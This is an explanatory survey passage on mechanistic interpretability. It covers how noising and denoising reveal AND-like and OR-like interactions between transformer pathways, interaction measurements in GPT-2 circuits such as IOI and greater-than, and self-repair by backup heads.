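Noising A starts with both pathways normal and ablates A. With an AND gate, noising either input destroys the output, so noising detects both inputs. With an OR gate, noising either input has no effect because the other is still normal, so noising detects neither. Denoising A starts with both pathways ablated and restores A. Restoring either input switches on an OR gate but not an AND gate, so denoising detects both inputs of the OR gate and neither input of the AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda use these cases to argue that noising and denoising are not mirror images. In every row, the loss from noising minus the gain from denoising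 equals the interaction.

They suggest that components in series tend to behave like AND gates, and parallel components that can replace each other like OR gates. The earlier "Nobel Peace" example is an AND gate because the neuron needs information about both words. Denoising can recover the answer by restoring just two paths, from "Nobel" to the attention head and from "Peace" to the neuron. Noising everything else requires keeping the whole route, including a third path from the head to the neuron. Denoising needs only a cross-section of the circuit because later components recompute their values from what it restores.

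Averaging the noising and denoising results gives one score per pathway, and for two pathways these scores sum to the total effect. But the average loses the distinction between an AND gate and an OR gate that the two separate results show, because each input scores ½ in both gates.

OR gates can also make automatic searches miss an input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built an OR gate in a tiny transformer with the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Their search algorithm, ACDC, tries removing one connection at a time and makes the removal permanent if the output barely changes. It removed the first input it tried, because the second was enough to keep the output at 1. It then had to keep the second, so the search order determined which input appeared in the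 circuit.

A method that ranked heads by gradients found neither input. When *x* and *y* are both 1, a small change to either leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero. An AND gate built as ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) has the same problem under denoising, because when both inputs are 0, a small change to either leaves the output at 0.

The sign of the interaction doesn't identify the gate. Suppose that A produces the output unless B blocks it. The score is then 1 when only A is kept and 0 in the other three runs, so the interaction is −1, as it is for an OR gate. But here B blocks the output, so it can't replace A. It is therefore better to report all four scores than the interaction alone.

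### A component and everything that goes around it

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies the four runs to a single component M and its bypass, which is everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream without going through M. For an attention head, the bypass is the incoming stream and the other heads in its layer. M and its bypass together carry everything that varies at that point, so the four runs are the normal run, the counterfactual run, and the two runs that noise or denoise M.

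The total effect of changing the prompt then has three parts:

total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction.

Denoising M measures the pure indirect effect, the gain from restoring M while the bypass stays counterfactual. The pure direct effect is the gain from restoring only the bypass. In the numerical example, if A is the component and B is its bypass, the total effect of 3 is the sum of 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

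Noising M gives 2, which is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. Researchers often use noising to rank components and treat the result as each component's own contribution. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the result also depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Denoising leaves out the interaction, so a component that works only in combination with others can seem to contribute nothing.

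Like any denoising result, the pure indirect effect covers all the routes that pass through M, not a single one.

These terms come from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through some intermediate variable. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates certain proteins and then works with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect on the disease alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero and the whole effect is interaction, as in an AND gate. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, note that statisticians often treat the interaction term as a nuisance, and argue that it can be informative in medicine. Vaidyanathan and colleagues make the same argument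 for neural networks.

The choice of replacement values also affects whether the total effect splits into three parts. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes VanderWeele's version of the decomposition, which compares the intermediate variable with a freely chosen reference value. This version has a fourth term, which is zero if the reference is the value that the variable takes without the treatment. For a neural network, that is the component's value on the counterfactual prompt. An average over many prompts is usually a different value, so mean ablation doesn't give the three-part split. To measure the three parts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore take replacement values from one counterfactual prompt at a time.

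### When is the interaction zero?

The interaction depends on how the later layers respond to two changes at once. Let *δ*_M be the change in M's output between the counterfactual and normal prompts, and *δ*_B the change in its bypass. Both are vectors that add to the residual stream. If *z*′ is the stream on the counterfactual prompt and Ψ is the function that turns the stream into a score, then

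interaction = Ψ(*z*′ + *δ*_M + *δ*_B) − Ψ(*z*′ + *δ*_M) − Ψ(*z*′ + *δ*_B) + Ψ(*z*′).

The four points at which this formula evaluates Ψ are the corners of a parallelogram. To relate the corners to the curvature of Ψ, Vaidyanathan and colleagues let M's change be a fraction *s* complete and the bypass's change a fraction *t* complete, and write the score as *g*(*s*, *t*). M's effect is the slope of *g* in the *s* direction, added up from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1. The interaction is the difference between this effect at *t* = 1 and at *t* = 0, so it adds up how much the slope changes as *t* increases:

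interaction = ∫∫ ∂²*g*/∂*s*∂*t* d*s* d*t* = *δ*_Mᵀ *H̄* *δ*_B.

Here *H̄* is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. This gives an upper limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ ‖*δ*_M‖ × ‖*δ*_B‖ × (greatest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram).

This result holds for changes of any size as long as Ψ is smooth, whereas the earlier result by Tan and colleagues holds for small changes. The usual parts of a transformer are smooth, including softmax, layer normalisation and the GELU function in GPT-2's MLPs. ReLU has a kink, so the limit doesn't apply to a network that uses it, but the four-run formula still does.

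Suppose the score is the product of two coordinates of the stream, much as an attention score multiplies a query by a key. M raises the first coordinate from 0 to 2, and the bypass raises the second from 0 to 3. Either change alone leaves the score at 0, but both together raise it to 6, so the interaction is 6. The curvature is 1, so the upper limit is also 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. A counterfactual prompt that halved both changes would reduce the interaction to 1.5.

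Now suppose the score is the sum of the *squares* of the same two coordinates. The curvature is 2 and the upper limit is 12, but M alone gives 4, the bypass alone gives 9 and both give 13, so the interaction is zero. This is because the score is additively separable, which means it is one function of M's change plus another function of the bypass's change, however curved those functions are. The interaction is also zero if Ψ is a linear function plus a constant, which is a special case of separability, or if M or its bypass doesn't change.

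Models compiled with Tracr are a poor test of whether a method can handle interactions, because they are usually separable. Tracr stores each variable of a program in its own dimensions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled programs, and in 99 of them the interaction was below 0.00001 in absolute value for every component and pair of inputs. In the other 30, an interaction could arise when an operation combined two variables that both changed, for example by comparing two counts.

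The upper limit also suggests that interactions will usually be small when the two prompts are very similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give the example of an earlier study that changed only "she" to "he" and found that noising and denoising gave nearly the same results for attention heads. This result is weak evidence that the same heads would be additive under a larger change.

### More than two pathways

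For three pathways, the interaction that involves all of them is

score(ABC) − score(AB) − score(AC) − score(BC) + score(A) + score(B) + score(C) − score(none),

where the letters show which pathways are kept. This is the part of the joint score that remains after subtracting the baseline, the three separate effects and the three pair interactions. The same rule, called inclusion–exclusion, works for any number of pathways. The score with all of them kept enters with a plus sign, and the sign flips each time one more pathway is missing.

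Each pathway can be kept or ablated, so measuring every interaction among *k* pathways takes 2^*k* runs per prompt. Three pathways take 8 runs and ten take 1,024. Treating each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit as a pathway would take about 67 million runs. Measuring only the pairs, with all other heads in the circuit ablated, would take 352 runs: one with no heads kept, 26 with one head and 325 with two.

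However, a pair's interaction can change with the state of the other pathways.

| Gate with three inputs | A–B interaction, C ablated | A–B interaction, C kept | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| OR | −1 | 0 | +1 |

A researcher would miss the AND gate's pair interaction by measuring with everything else ablated, and the OR gate's by measuring with everything else intact. The three-way interaction is the difference between the pair interactions in these two conditions. It is +1 for both gates, so it doesn't distinguish AND from OR, even by sign.

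Aghilar and colleagues give a more extreme example with three inputs, in which the output is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1. When random values replace the ablated inputs, knowing any two inputs gives no information about the output, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Only the three-way interaction shows that the inputs matter. Some standard interaction scores give the pairs nonzero values, but only because they divide the three-way effect among the pairs.

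They instead measure a pair's interaction in every possible state of the other components and record the largest positive and largest negative values. This separates the three-input gates in the table, since the AND gate's interactions are never negative and the OR gate's are never positive. It still takes all 2^*k* runs, which limited their full test on IOI to ten heads. Noise will also tend to inflate the recorded values, because they are the extremes of many estimates.

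Treating a whole set of components as one pathway takes less computation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure the loss from ablating a head twice, once with the set intact and once with it ablated. The difference between the two measurements is the interaction between that head and the set, up to sign. If the set is the three name movers in the IOI circuit, this interaction combines seven terms: three for pairs of heads, three for triples and one for all four heads.

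Testing the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small this way takes 284 runs, compared with 1,136 to measure the seven terms separately for each head. But it doesn't show which name movers are responsible, and a total near zero might consist of large terms that cancel.

### Losses reverse the sign

Many studies start with the intact model and report how much score is lost. For a group of ablated components, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a cross-component interaction, which for a pair is

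loss(both ablated) − loss(A ablated) − loss(B ablated).

Replacing each loss with the full score minus the ablated score gives

−score(both kept) + score(B kept) + score(A kept) − score(neither kept),

because ablating A leaves only B from the pair, and the other way around. This is the negative of the interaction defined above. An AND gate loses 1 whether we ablate A, B or both, so the cross-component term is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. For an OR gate it is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. To convert a pair's value to the convention used here, multiply it by −1.

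The same paper's interaction between a component and its bypass has the opposite sign convention and needs no conversion. The cross-component terms for three pathways don't need it either, because the sign reverses only when the number of pathways is even. Gong and colleagues also define their terms on losses, so the same conversion applies.

In Xu's experiment on Pythia, the joint loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses by 27 percentage points, so the cross-component term is +27 and the interaction is −27. The rest of the model was intact in this experiment, so the result may not match one from keep-only tests, even after the signs are made consistent.

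Labels such as "redundancy" and "synergy" make the problem worse. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and selected MLP neurons in AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model. The separate effects summed to about 7.6, and the joint effect was 1.8 less than that sum, which the paper interprets as redundancy between the two groups. But an AND gate gives the same pattern, because ablating a second input does no further damage once the gate is off. We would also expect a shortfall if the neurons read information from the heads, even with no duplication. Under this paper's definitions, two perfect duplicates would count as "coupled", because the damage appears only when both are ablated.

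*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) has the same difficulty. It tested eight groups of three features in a model of gene activity, ablating all seven combinations of features in each group. The paper treats a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects as redundancy. But most of the groups contained features from the same biological process, which might work in series. The labels would be right for *gains* from restoring components, since restoring two duplicates together produces a smaller gain than the sum of the gains from restoring each alone.

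### Sorting edges into gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify edges without measuring every pair. They search for one circuit with noising and another with denoising, then compare the two. Edges found only by noising are AND edges, edges found only by denoising are OR edges, and edges found by both are what they call ADDER edges, whose effects sum.

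They also work out which edges each test requires. The smallest circuit that passes a keep-only test contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. So a circuit can do well on either test and still leave out real inputs.

To check the classification, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges of the same type that led into the same component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They repeated this 30 times for each component and measured the change in KL divergence. For AND edges, removing two had about the same effect as removing one. For OR edges, removing one had little effect. For ADDER edges, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

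The result for AND edges is the most informative, because the classification doesn't guarantee that a second removal does little further damage. The result for OR edges follows partly from the classification, since the noising search left these edges out. The ADDER result doesn't show that the effects add exactly. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, so if two edges had equal and additive effects on the logits, removing both would increase KL divergence about four times as much as removing one.

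The classification also depends on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes some ADDER edges that the smaller denoising circuit leaves out, and these count as AND edges. Chen and colleagues tested a noising circuit of 100 edges against denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges, and chose circuits of equal size. This makes the numbers of AND and OR edges equal, so the counts can't show which type is more common in the model.

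The method has two further limits. An edge can interact with any part of the model, so an AND edge may depend on something outside its component's inputs. The three types also omit the case where one input blocks another. If A produces the output unless B blocks it, only denoising detects A and only noising detects B. The method would therefore classify A as an OR edge and B as an AND edge, although they belong to the same gate.

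Chen and colleagues then compared the edge types with the roles Wang and colleagues had assigned to heads in the IOI circuit. AND edges into the same component almost always came from heads with different roles. For example, name movers received AND edges from both S-inhibition and induction heads. OR edges into the same component almost always came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. ADDER edges often came from MLPs and tended to combine early and late layers.

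We would expect this pattern if heads with the same role can replace each other and heads with different roles supply different information. However, the comparison covers only one task and one search method, and it has no baseline for how often randomly chosen edges into the same component would share a role. OR edges also tended to connect nearby layers, where the heads that feed a component are more likely to have the same role anyway.

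## How strongly do pathways interact in real models?

Experiments that ablated components together found some interactions as large as the separate effects. The best-known argument that interactions are small in practice comes from earlier research on factual recall, such as completing "The Colosseum is in the country of". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) concluded in *Summing Up the Facts* that models answer such prompts by adding the outputs of several independent mechanisms.

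### Factual recall as a sum

Chughtai and colleagues studied 106 prompts in Pythia-2.8B. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate how much each head and MLP adds directly to a token's logit, apart from the final rescaling. They found four kinds of contribution. In a prompt asking which country the Colosseum is in, subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote words associated with it, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs also promote many countries. All four raise the logit for "Italy", so it ends up highest.

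Subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares exclude several components that lower that logit.

The mechanisms also seem to work separately. Subject heads promote "basketball" after "Michael Jordan" even when the correct answer to the prompt is a country. The outputs of relation heads depend little on the subject. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with those from a prompt about a different athlete, the model was no worse on average at naming the sport.

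However, "additive" has a weaker meaning in this study than in ablation tests. It means that several components each raise the right answer's logit and together raise it further. Apart from the rescaling, direct contributions to the logits always sum, even if the components affect one another earlier in the network. The researchers cut each mechanism's direct connection to the logits, which raised the loss by 11% to 714%. But they cut only one mechanism at a time, so they didn't measure an interaction.

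Their own toy example shows that circuits can have additive effects on a logit but still interact in determining the answer. In the example, a model must decide whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "yes" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The interaction in the logit is zero, but the logit is positive only if both circuits contribute, so the answer behaves like an AND gate.

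The separation was also weaker in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. One of its relation heads promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, although it attended only to the relation. When the researchers stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player. Information about the subject had evidently reached the relation's tokens before the head attended to them.

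*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still cites the additive account as a refinement of the standard picture, but a pure sum can't explain every fact. If a person was born in Paris and died in Rome, both cities are associated with that person, so adding "cities" to "things associated with this person" can't determine which one is the birthplace. None of the ten relations that Chughtai and colleagues studied posed this problem.

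A model could recall facts by selecting instead of adding. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), small transformers stored a subject's attributes together in its embedding, and an MLP selected the one that matched the relation. The same MLP worked fairly well on new random facts without retraining, once the researchers wrote those facts into the embeddings. This kind of selection is closer to an AND gate than to a sum, because it needs both the subject and the relation.

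Additive routes can also contain interactions. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The year affects the answer by two routes. Information about the year passes to the subject's tokens in the early to middle layers, and directly to the final token from the middle layers onward. Niwa and colleagues conclude that the two routes' contributions add up.

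Within the subject's route, however, the effects of the year and the subject don't simply add. When the researchers replaced the state at the subject's last token with its state for another year, the model shifted towards the answer for that year. A general shift for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect, so most of the year's effect depends on who the subject is.

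### The IOI circuit and the rest of the model

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. Each counterfactual prompt used the same template with three new names, so no name appeared twice.

Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average. Ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68, and the drop was smaller than with the circuit ablation on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. This is because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is present. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is already ablated, because on their own they push the model towards the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is the difference between these two changes, 2.52.

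In the same runs, the circuit's apparent importance depends heavily on whether its heads are the only ones kept or the only ones ablated. Keeping only the circuit's heads recovers 61% of the effect of all the heads, (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68, while ablating only those heads removes 129% of it, 4.75 / 3.68.

Such a large interaction could arise without any strongly linked pair of heads. There are 26 × 118 = 3,068 pairs with one head in the circuit and one outside it, so an average interaction of less than 0.001 per pair would be enough to produce it. Interactions among three or more heads could also contribute.

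Individual heads can also interact strongly with the rest of the model. For several of the circuit's heads, the table compares the gain from denoising the head with the loss from noising it. The difference is the head's interaction with its bypass.

| Head | Role | Gain from denoising | Loss from noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.00 | 0.54 | +0.54 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.00 | 0.45 | +0.45 |
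| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | +1.06 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | +1.24 |
| 9.9 | Name-mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | +0.37 |
| 11.10 | Negative name-mover | −0.85 | −0.83 | +0.02 |

The first four heads contribute almost nothing without the rest of the circuit, so nearly all of their effect comes from interaction with it. Head 9.9, by contrast, can raise the correct name's score by itself, but removing it from the intact model has little effect, probably because later heads compensate. A single number for the importance of any of these five heads would be misleading.

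### Heads in series

The IOI circuit also allows a test of whether components in series need each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads that supply them with information. All 36 interactions were positive, from 0.004 to 0.503, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. (The paper lists them as negative because it computes them from losses.)

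The strongest interaction was between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Ablating them separately has effects of 1.21 and 1.08, but ablating both has an effect of 1.79, less than the 2.30 expected if the effects added. In a complete AND gate, ablating the second head would have no further effect. Ablating head 5.5 still has about half its usual effect after head 8.6 is ablated. The median interaction was about 0.07. We would expect weak interactions between single heads if several heads supply similar information, because ablating one leaves the others in place.

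Aghilar and colleagues found a similar pattern among 45 pairs of IOI heads, using a different ablation and measure. The strongest positive interaction was again between an induction head (5.5) and an S-inhibition head (7.3), while heads with the same role mostly overlapped.

The S-inhibition heads also affect the two negative name movers, but all eight of these interactions are negative, from −0.11 to −0.63. Ablating head 10.7 normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 when head 8.6 is already ablated. The negative name mover depends on the S-inhibition head to lower the logit difference, which reverses the sign of the interaction. So the sign of an interaction doesn't show whether two components are in series.

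### Four MLPs in the greater-than circuit

In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues, who found the circuit, described its early MLPs as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 doesn't rely on MLP 1. If the MLPs formed only a chain, we would expect positive interactions.

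Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompts. They measured the average logit of the valid endings minus the average logit of the others, and took replacement values from prompts whose starting year ends in 01. With the signs converted, the interactions were:

| Pair | Mean ablation | Values from one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 0 and MLP 1 | +0.286 | +0.282 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 2 | +0.391 | +0.429 |
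| MLP 0 and MLP 3 | +0.361 | +0.394 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 | −0.216 | −0.194 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 3 | +0.039 | +0.057 |
| MLP 2 and MLP 3 | −0.134 | −0.087 |

Under mean ablation, removing MLP 1 alone worsens performance by 0.374, and removing MLP 2 alone worsens it by 0.517. Removing both worsens it by 1.107, about 24% more than the sum. Each MLP helps more when the other is absent, so MLP 2 probably duplicates part of what MLP 1 does. A researcher who tested them one at a time would underestimate their combined effect.

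Changing the type of ablation moved each interaction by less than 0.05 and never reversed its sign. This is reassuring because recovery scores can depend heavily on the type of ablation.

### Interaction within a pathway

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* measured interactions between two pathways in five models that answer questions about images. Each question asks whether an image contains an object that isn't there. The grounding pathway consists of the attention and MLP layers that support the right answer more when the model answers correctly. The hallucination pathway consists of the layers that support it more when the model wrongly answers "yes".

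The researchers added enough noise to the image to reduce the models to chance accuracy. They then restored the normal values of one component at a time, or of a whole pathway at once. The effect of restoring a whole pathway averaged 0.32 times the sum of the effects of restoring its components separately. This ratio ranged from 0.07 to 0.69 across five models, two pathways, and correct and wrong answers. The researchers concluded that each pathway's components carry overlapping information.

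These figures describe interactions among the components within each pathway, not between the grounding and hallucination pathways. The researchers treated the two pathways separately because their effects have opposite signs, which would make a combined total hard to interpret. Measuring the interaction between the pathways would require the usual four runs.

Even within a pathway, a low ratio doesn't always indicate overlap, because the paper adds up the sizes of the separate effects and ignores their signs. If six components each raise the score by 1, four each lower it by 1, and their effects are perfectly additive, the joint effect is 2 but the sizes sum to 10, so the ratio is 0.2. Such cancellation probably matters here, because many of the pathways contained both positive and negative effects.

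Components in series can also produce a low ratio, because a late layer's normal output already includes the effects of earlier layers. If restoring any one of three layers in a chain recovers the whole answer, restoring all three together has one third of the sum of their separate effects, even though each layer does a different step.

The paper also reports that restoring the grounding pathway's components tends to favour the right answer when the model was originally right and the wrong answer when it was originally wrong. The paper suggests that hallucination redirects what these components represent. But restoring values from a run that ended in a wrong answer should pull the model towards that answer anyway, so this reversal is partly a result of how the test is designed.

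### Comparing the sizes

For knock-out tests, dividing the joint loss by the sum of the separate losses gives a common scale. A ratio of 1 means the losses add, a ratio below 1 means the interaction is positive, and a ratio above 1 means it is negative.

Two of the comparisons below come from more specialised models. One is AlphaMed-8B, one of the medical models in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*. The other is a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ablated pairs of heads in this transformer.

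| Parts ablated | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI circuit heads and all other heads | 6.19 | 3.68 | 0.59 |
| IOI heads 8.6 and 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 0.78 |
| Greater-than MLPs 1 and 2 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| AlphaMed-8B heads and MLP neurons | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.76 |
| Jet classifier, two heads in the first layer | 2.24 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

The jet paper calls its two heads redundant, but if they were duplicates, ablating either one alone would do little damage and ablating both would do more. The damage from the two separate ablations sums to 2.24, so ablating at least one of the heads alone must do damage of 1.12 or more. Ablating both reduces the damage to 0.73, so the model may rely on a balance between them.

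Several of these examples are the strongest in their studies. Pairs of heads from different layers of the jet classifier were roughly independent, and the interactions in the other medical models were at most 0.36. When Gong and colleagues ablated a random set of 11 heads in GPT-2 small, the joint loss was close to the sum of the individual losses, but it was nearly twice the sum for the name movers and their backups. Reporting only the most striking pair from a study can therefore make interactions look more common than they are.

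In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, the ratio fell from 0.74 for pairs of features to 0.59 for groups of three from the same biological process. The one group that mixed processes had a similar ratio, 0.56, so a shared process alone doesn't explain the low ratios.

### When are interactions small?

Interactions tend to be smaller when the normal and counterfactual prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the replacement values of six IOI heads from normal to counterfactual, and each head's interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

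They also ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising. The two rankings would be identical if there were no interactions. Their rank correlation was 0.996 for a task in which the counterfactual only changes a word from singular to plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three new ones. Some larger models had lower correlations, such as 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium. These correlations are only a rough guide to the size of the interactions, because many heads have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise.

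Choosing similar prompts can reduce interactions by hiding part of the circuit. With swapped names, noising left all four induction heads out of the top 26, but with three new names it ranked head 5.5 second. A researcher could therefore find good additivity just because the test misses the heads that interact.

The strength of the interaction also depends on where the pathways meet. Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on subject-verb agreement and on prompts that give two people different attributes, such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue". Shu changed two pieces of information in the models' internal values, delivering the changes either to the same token position or to separate ones. The interaction was larger at a shared position in all 18 combinations of model, task and depth. We would expect this because changes at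 the same position pass through the same MLPs, while changes at separate positions can meet only after an attention head brings them together. Shu measured the interaction's typical size, ignoring its sign, so the result doesn't show whether the pathways depended on each other or overlapped.

Finally, a component's interaction with its bypass should be small if the layers after it are nearly linear. Only one MLP and the final rescaling come after the three IOI circuit heads in the last layer. These heads' interactions are at most 0.02 in size, although ablating two of them changes the logit difference by 0.36 and 0.83. Most programs compiled with Tracr have no interactions, because their variables stay separate. Even in the 30 programs that did have some, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. Success on these programs is therefore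 weak evidence that a circuit-finding method can handle a trained model.

Linearity doesn't remove interactions between components in series. Shu changed the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B along a direction that represents whether the two people's attributes match. The change was so small that the rest of the network was effectively linear. Shu measured how it affected the model's preference for the right person's attribute while holding selected late attention layers, late MLPs, both or neither at their original values.

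The total effect was −7.4 thousandths of a logit per unit of change. Routes through the attention layers alone contributed −12.7, routes through both the attention layers and the MLPs contributed +6.0, and all other routes contributed about −0.8. The +6.0 is also the interaction between the two sets of layers, because holding either set fixed cuts the routes that pass through both. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same calculation gave −0.6, which was not clearly different from zero.

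## What happens when the network compensates for a missing pathway?

Ablating one component can change what later components do, because they read the residual stream that it writes to. Later components may partly compensate for the ablated one, which researchers call self-repair. In that case, the ablation has also changed the behaviour of components that the experimenter meant to leave alone.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this compensation by comparing a head's direct effect with the drop in the correct token's logit when they ablate the head. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to that logit without passing through later components. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

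### Early findings

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022, when they disabled the three name movers in the IOI circuit and other heads made up for much of the loss. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues then found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023).

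One study ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing its output with values from other prompts. In the study's examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the model's top answer. The late MLPs, which normally lower that answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

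MLPs can compensate for an ablated head without any component taking over the head's function. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and they found that a few neurons often account for much of it, though which neurons do so varied between prompts. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

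Rushing and Nanda also showed that self-repair occurs on ordinary text and after a single head is ablated. The repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head even raised the correct logit.

Layer normalisation causes part of this. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's length. A head with a large direct effect usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so ablating it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number *S*′, which enlarges everything that remains:

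change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.2 and losing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough.

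*Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes much less of the compensation to rescaling, at most 4.5% in a task where models judge statements true or false. The two percentages have different denominators. The second study also measured a difference between logits, which is usually smaller than a single logit, so rescaling increases it less.

### Three name movers and eight backups

A knock-out test can miss a lot in the IOI circuit. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and the eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled backups, first one at a time and then in groups. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

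| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating the name movers causes a loss of 0.28 when the backups are intact and 1.00 when the backups are already ablated, even though either group seems almost dispensable when ablated alone.

The model keeps most of its preference for the right name because other heads' direct contributions rise when the name movers are removed. The name movers directly add 2.52 to the logit difference. After their removal, the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rises slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. Gong and colleagues credit the backups with preserving the behaviour, but about half of the compensation comes from heads without the backup label. Those heads include the two negative name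 movers, which have less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the eight backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backups could respond.

### Finding backups by removing what they back up

Gong and colleagues turned this behaviour into a search method, conditional co-ablation. The researcher has to supply a primary set, here the three name movers, and the method ranks the other 141 heads as follows:

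1. Ablate each head twice, once with the primary set intact and once with it ablated, and record how the logits change each time.
2. Convert each change into a size. This is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probability for each token and averaged over prompts.
3. Subtract the size in the intact model from the size with the primary set removed, and rank the heads by this growth.

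The method scores a head by how much its effect grows from one condition to the other, so a backup scores highly and a head whose effect stays the same scores zero, however important it is. The method doesn't need labels for the right answers because it measures changes to the whole output distribution.

Measuring heads one at a time in the intact model can fail completely. Let *q* be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is ablated, and let *b* be the activity of a backup. Suppose the output is

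*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*,

and that another head, equally active, has no influence on the output at all. In the intact model *q* is 1, so the output is 1 whatever the value of *b*. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to *b* is zero. The same is true of the irrelevant head. Any score based on a head's activity, its gradient and the effect of ablating it must therefore rank the two equally. Once *q* is 0, the output equals *b*, and only the backup matters.

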